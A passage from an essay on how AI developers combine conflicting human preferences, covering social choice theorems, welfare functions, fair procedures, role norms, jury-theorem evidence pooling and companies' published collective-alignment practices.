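2. When people's preferences conflict, a single policy must favor some people over others.
3. No description of people's preferences determines how to resolve the conflict.
4. A developer who serves everyone with one policy therefore relies on a value judgment about how to resolve it.

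A personalized reward model describes what a person wants only if its training data record that person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that training methods often confuse people's overall preferences with their judgments under a particular norm. A rater asked which answer is less harmful may pick a refusal, even though they would rather receive the other answer. A reward model fitted to that choice partly reflects the developer's decision to ask about harm, so the data already contain some of the value judgment. Even a perfect record of what each person wants would not determine whose wants the deployed policy should satisfy.

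Preferences don't always conflict. If everyone ranks the same response first, the sum, the minimum and the usual voting rules all pick it. Wojtowicz and colleagues make this a requirement, arguing that people with identical preferences have no conflict to resolve. (A developer might still refuse to tell a population of smokers that smoking is safe, but then the developer doubts whether to satisfy preferences at all, not how to combine them.) A conflict can also disappear when someone finds a response that satisfies both sides. In the film-review test of MaxMin-RLHF, one review could be both positive and short.

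Giving users different outputs removes the conflict too, as long as each user cares only about their own. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a conflict can remain when users also care about what others receive. In a version of his example, a chatbot can send a racy story to a prudish user, to a lewd user or to nobody. The prudish user most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd user read it. The lewd user most wants the prudish user to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each user decides whether he receives the story, sending it to nobody beats sending it to the prudish user, and sending it to the lewd user beats sending it to nobody. But both users prefer sending it to the prudish user over sending it to the lewd one. Every option loses to another, so the provider must either override a user's choice about what he receives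 or ignore a preference that both users share.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF, but its example doesn't work. From best to worst, one annotator ranks three statements about a political party "it's complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "it's complicated", "fascist". Picking "not fascist" respects both personal choices that Mishra wants to protect, and no other statement is better for both annotators. The theorem is still sound, and it shows that separate outputs don't remove every conflict.

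Where conflict remains, a shared policy can't satisfy everyone. *Mission Impossible* (2026) argues this for groups whose moral judgments are each coherent but contradict one another, and adds that under stronger disagreement the combined policy may suit none of them. For example, suppose three equal groups each want a model to refuse just one of three kinds of request, and each group picks a different kind. A majority vote on each kind permits all three, so every group gets a policy it considers too permissive.

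The most important step is the claim that preferences can't settle the matter. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with two people and two actions. One action gives them utilities of 3 and 0, and the other gives them 1 each. The first has the higher sum, and the second has the higher minimum. We know exactly how much each person gets from each action and that their scores are comparable, so people who disagree about which action to take disagree about how much priority the worse-off person should have.

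Theorems can narrow the choice of rule, but only by adding premises about what makes a rule good. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with just two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats people equally, treats the options equally and lets one extra supporter break a tie. Most people would accept those conditions, but they are still judgments about fairness, and they ignore how strongly people feel.

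A developer can deploy a rule without making a value judgment, as those who pooled comparisons did when they unknowingly adopted the Borda rule. An and Du warn that training objectives in general may carry normative commitments nobody intended. It is therefore more accurate to say that a rule for resolving conflicts *needs* a justification in terms of values, whether or not anyone has given one.

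### Judging responses and judging claims

Personalization removed the judgment that some responses are better than others, such as that a gentle answer is better than a blunt one. Combining the reward models requires a judgment about people's claims, which someone can make without reading any answers. For instance, they must decide whether a small gain for a badly served user matters more than a larger gain for a satisfied one.

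The difference has practical value. Two residents who disagree about car-free streets can agree to settle the question by majority vote, and the loser can accept the result without changing their mind. The developer also has far fewer decisions to make, choosing an exponent and a set of weights for the welfare function instead of judging the responses to every prompt.

But once preferences are known, the rule determines how each response is judged. In the earlier example of car-free streets, summing the rewards selects an expansion with exemptions, while a majority vote selects a broad expansion. A developer who has seen the residents' rewards and wants the broad expansion can get it by announcing a belief in majority rule. The two kinds of judgment stay separate only if the developer chooses the rule for reasons that would still hold if it produced the other answer. The developer can show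 this by committing to a rule before calculating its results, or by using the same rule for many questions so that nobody can tailor it to one of them.

The developer also still makes some of the same value judgments about responses. Excluding malicious preferences, or deciding which answers count as reasonable, means judging what people want as well as how to weigh it. These exclusions can matter more than the formula, because no exponent or weight can select the opponents' favorite answer once the developer has removed it from the list of candidates.

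So the value judgment that returns is mostly new, with part of the old one remaining in the exclusions. I expect people to agree on it more easily than on the judgments about responses, but that is a guess and doesn't follow from the argument.

### Whether an explicit rule is enough

Mishra is more pessimistic and argues that any model trained by democratic feedback will be misaligned with each of its users in some respect. This is because Arrow's theorem rules out a voting rule with every property one might want, and Sen's theorem rules out one that respects everyone's private preferences. On this view, collecting everyone's preferences brings a developer no closer to deciding whose values to use. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

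That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the theorems support. They show that every rule has some defect, but some defects are worse than others. A dictatorship and instant runoff both violate one of Arrow's conditions, yet few people would consider them equally good. Giving up a condition is also different from deciding that blunt answers are better than gentle ones.

Narrower models reduce conflict but don't eliminate it. Conitzer and colleagues compare using them to diners splitting up and going to different restaurants. Some institutions can't split up, such as a national government that wants one system for all its citizens. Separate systems may also have to deal with one another, and their different goals could then bring them into conflict.

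Conitzer and colleagues accept that someone must choose a rule and argue for choosing it openly. One of their proposals changes a single step of standard training. Several people rank the candidate responses to each prompt, a stated rule combines their rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. Another proposal is to predict how a representative sample of people would rate each response and combine the predicted ratings with a stated welfare function. In both cases, an outsider can see where the disagreement was resolved and propose a different rule. Freedman's jury of personalized reward models is also open in this way because anyone can check how each model ranked the answers.

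This is an improvement over pooling, where the developer may not know which rule is in use. But people can't learn much from a published formula about how it will affect them. A developer could truthfully say that it maximizes Nash welfare after adding a constant to everyone's rewards that makes the result the same as maximizing their sum. It would be more useful to publish example prompts where another common rule would have given a different answer, and to say who gains and who loses.

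Publishing the rule also doesn't give a company the right to decide, though it helps critics challenge the decision. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that when reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions provide neither enough reason to think a controversial output is correct nor enough political legitimacy to impose it anyway.

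### Fair procedures and fair principles

If legitimacy is missing, a fair procedure might supply it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles for AI, which people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than for the true moral principles. He considers three ways to find them: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance; and using social choice methods to combine people's actual views.

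Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims in *A Matter of Principle*. They object that popular targets such as "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They want principles that come from fair processes, because a developer can justify those to the people who have to live with the system. A resident who loses the argument about car-free streets has less to complain about if they had a fair say in the process that produced the city's rule.

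A fair process is hard to define without settling some of the questions it was supposed to answer. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, is about how a procedure should treat people whose claims differ in strength. It follows the philosopher John Broome, who argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need the same kidney and one has twice as strong a claim, then on this view a lottery should give that patient a two-thirds chance. Someone else might think it fair to always give the kidney to the patient with the stronger claim, and would design a different procedure.

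Agreed principles also leave much undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the principles either conflict or don't favor either answer. If a worried patient asks about a scan result, for example, a principle of giving full information might favor one answer and a principle of reducing anxiety another, so the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges who interpret the law, and argues that annotators have too much freedom in these decisions and receive too little scrutiny. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution for an AI system is itself made by combining people's views about principles.

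Fair procedures are still useful. People who disagree about the ideal procedure may still agree that some are clearly unfair, such as one that consults only a company's staff. A fair procedure can also give a decision legitimacy, as an election does for a government's policies, even though the decision still rests on a value judgment.

### Norms for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the assumption, shared by the other positions, that preferences are the right thing to combine. It argues that preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that they change over time and between contexts. An AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems would then have different norms, and nobody would need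 to add up the preferences of all humanity.

Human roles work similarly. A teacher doesn't set grades to maximize the class's total satisfaction, or give a student a higher grade for caring more about grades. Likewise, a norm that medical assistants give correct doses rules out a wrong dose, however many users would like to hear it. Such norms remove some conflicts before rewards are combined. They also give users less reason to exaggerate, since the strength of their feelings no longer determines the answer.

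But people also disagree about norms. Some think a good assistant should warn users about risky plans, while others think it should keep its opinions to itself. If everyone must agree before a norm takes effect, a single holdout can block it, and the result then depends on what happens when there is no agreement. If a majority is enough, someone has to decide how large it must be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists prioritarian, egalitarian and contractualist ways of collecting people's normative judgments, and these differ in how much weight they give to the people who would lose most.

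Conitzer and colleagues describe an intermediate design in which principles take the place of voters. People rank responses and explain their rankings using a fixed list of principles. The system learns to rate responses on each principle separately, then learns how to combine the ratings. This makes people's reasons visible, but the last step is still a rule for combining ratings.

Role norms therefore seem most useful as limits on what the combining rule may choose. They settle cases where the role is well understood, such as giving the correct dose, but help less with contested questions about tone, politics or risk, where personalized rewards are likely to differ most.

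### Combining as pooling evidence

The argument so far relies on the descriptive reading of reward scores. On the quality reading, scores measure how good responses are, so combining them is a way to reduce error. The best way to combine them then depends on probability theory, not on a view about fairness.

The classic result is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and an odd number $n$ of raters each pick the correct one with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

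$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p=0.6$, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with three raters, 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101. The probability approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. This is the idea behind what Conitzer and colleagues call epistemic democracy, where people vote to settle questions of fact.

The theorem depends on two conditions:

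- **Competence:** each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, so $p$ is above one half.
- **Independence:** once we know which answer is correct, learning that one rater got it right tells us nothing about whether another did.

If competence fails, adding raters makes things worse. With $p=0.4$, a majority of 101 raters is right only 2 percent of the time.

Failures of independence are harder to notice. Suppose a popular myth misleads raters on a fifth of questions. Each rater is right only 30 percent of the time on those questions and 67.5 percent of the time on the rest, which still averages 60 percent. But the majority vote of a large group will be wrong on nearly every question affected by the myth, so its accuracy can never rise much above 80 percent, however many raters the developer hires.

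Raters also differ in skill. If both answers are equally likely at the start and raters err independently, each vote from rater $i$ multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, with weights

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time. Conitzer and colleagues note that such weighted voting violates anonymity, the democratic norm that every vote counts the same. Unequal votes make sense for deciding which dose is correct, but they would be hard to defend for deciding whether answers should be blunt or gentle.

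Values still matter when developers act on the evidence, because two developers can agree on the probability that some instructions are harmless and disagree about whether to provide them. Suppose the raters' votes imply a 90 percent chance that the instructions are harmless, and both developers assign a value of 1 to providing harmless instructions. If one assigns −5 to providing harmful ones, answering has an expected value of 0.4. If the other assigns −20, the expected value is −1.1 and that developer should refuse.

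There is also more than one way to pool judgments. Suppose a moderation policy removes a post if it is insulting and aimed at a real person. One reviewer thinks the post is both, a second thinks it is only insulting, and a third thinks it is only aimed at a real person. A majority vote on each condition would remove the post, since each condition gets two votes out of three, but a majority vote on whether to remove it would keep it. Conitzer and colleagues mention such logically inconsistent results as a known danger. On the quality reading, a developer can at least treat the choice of method as a question of accuracy and test which method does better on posts whose correct classification is known.

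Suppose each personalized reward model scores a response as its true quality plus that person's bias, $r_i(y)=q(y)+b_i(y)$. Averaging removes the biases only if they cancel out. If 70 percent of raters overrate long answers by 1 point and 30 percent underrate them by 1 point, the average overrates long answers by 0.4 points, no matter how many raters take part. The developer can't detect this error from comparisons alone, because a bias that most raters share looks just like quality. Detecting it requires an independent check, such as whether the answers are correct. Many factual questions have such a check, but contested moral questions have no agreed answer key, so it is difficult to tell whether raters meet the competence condition on them.

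Evidence pooling therefore avoids the argument when a question has a correct answer, and a developer should separate such questions from conflicts of preference or value. Current models may not be much help in telling them apart. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 91 prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. The models handled the underlying problem properly in 13.7 percent of their responses, and at least partly in 27.2 percent. The prompts were synthetic and the researchers call the test a pilot, so these figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. For lasting disagreements about values, Bao and colleagues recommend presenting several positions, personalizing, or involving the people affected in the decision.

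### Voting on the rule

Letting people choose the rule, rather than imposing one, still requires a way to combine their votes on it. Suppose the city with the car-free streets has to choose between majority rule and the sum, and residents judge each rule only by what they get from it. If the city decides by majority vote, the 55 percent who want a broad expansion vote for majority rule, because it gives them one. If the city instead chooses the rule that gives residents the higher average reward, it chooses the sum, by 2.05 to 1.65. In both cases, the method used to choose between the rules favors the rule it is based on, so the original disagreement remains.

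Choosing one rule for many decisions at once can help. Suppose the city will face 100 similar questions, and on each one every resident is equally likely to end up in anyone's position. Every resident then expects a total of about 205 under the sum and 165 under majority rule, so they all prefer the sum. This unanimity stops the regress, because any reasonable way of combining their votes on the rule gives the same result. But it depends on people changing sides from one question to the next. If the same 55 percent win every majority vote, they have no selfish reason to give up majority rule.

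In practice, regresses of this kind end when someone chooses the rule. The drafters of the United States Constitution decided that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it, although the Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to changes. The public had not voted beforehand to approve the nine-state threshold. People can still come to accept a rule that starts this way, particularly if it includes a way to amend it.

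The regress is therefore a good objection to the claim that voting can remove the value judgment entirely, but a weaker objection to voting on rules. People may agree more about rules than about responses, and where several plausible rules lead to the same policy, nobody needs to choose between them.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

A developer could also infer a welfare function from past decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues show how to do this for a single decision-maker, such as a public health official. They assume the official ranks actions by a weighted power mean, a family that includes the sum, the product and the minimum. They then estimate the exponent and each person's weight.

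A few choices can narrow down the official's exponent. Suppose that two people count equally, and the official prefers an action that gives them utilities of 2 and 2 to one that gives them 4 and 1. The two actions tie at an exponent of 0, and the unequal one ranks higher at any exponent above 0, so the official's exponent must be negative. If the official also prefers the action with utilities of 4 and 1 to one that gives both people 1.6, the exponent must be between −1 and 0, because those two actions tie at −1.

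Pardeshi and colleagues prove that when the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. When the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. They also allow for mistaken comparisons, which they assume are more common when two actions have similar welfare. The method would still require a lot of resources in a country of about 100 million people.

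Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American food charity. Earlier researchers had estimated how much 18 people involved with the charity, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued giving a donation to each of hundreds of organizations. Pardeshi and colleagues chose an exponent and weights, generated noisy decisions from them, and checked whether the method could recover them. Its estimates of the weights improved with more data and less noise, though the estimated exponent varied more when the data were comparisons and the true exponent was negative. The experiment shows that the method can find a welfare function when one exists, but it doesn't show that any real official has one.

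The method also takes everyone's utilities as given. In a weighted sum, doubling someone's utilities has the same effect as doubling their weight, so a low weight may mean that the official neglected that person, or only that the developer measured their utility on a larger scale.

The result describes how one person made decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using it to understand a decision-maker's priorities, or to imitate a successful one. Calling a decision-maker successful involves a judgment about which decisions were good. A model that imitated an official who neglected a minority would reproduce that neglect.

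Learning from many people instead of one brings back the value judgment, because the result depends on how their views are combined. Suppose half the public would measure welfare by a power mean with an exponent of 1 and half by one with an exponent of −1. An unequal action gives two people utilities of 4 and 1, and an equal action gives them 2.03 each. Averaging the exponents gives 0, which favors the equal action by 2.03 to 2. Averaging the two halves' welfare scores favors the unequal action by 2.05 to 2.03. A vote between the actions is a tie. Learning can replace guesses about people's views on fairness with evidence, but the developer still has to decide what to do when those views differ.

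### What developers have published

Mishra wrote in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report voting rules in the documents that accompany their models. Collective Constitutional AI, a project from the same year, did use an explicit rule. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The voting platform, Polis, sorted participants into groups with similar opinions. It then estimated the share of each group that agreed with a principle and multiplied those shares to get the principle's score.

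This score is related to Nash welfare and gives each group equal weight. Suppose one group has 90 percent of the participants and another has 10 percent. A statement supported by 95 percent of the large group and half of the small one scores 0.475. A statement with 70 percent support in both groups scores higher, at 0.49, although its overall support is 70 percent and the other statement's is more than 90 percent. There are good reasons to favor statements that appeal to both groups, but a simple vote count would reverse the order.

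More recent documents give less detail about how to combine people's views. *Collective Alignment*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, reports a survey in which over 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible responses to contested prompts. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. Its staff adopted some proposals and rejected others. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. They got feedback from outside experts but did not hold a public vote.

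Neither document commits its company to a formula that turns public preferences into default behavior. Staff judgment may produce better results than a formula, especially when a popular proposal is dangerous. But without one, participants can't tell how much support a proposal needed to succeed, or whether strong opposition from a small group could have stopped it. A company could answer both questions and keep its veto by stating a rule in advance and explaining each decision to override the result.
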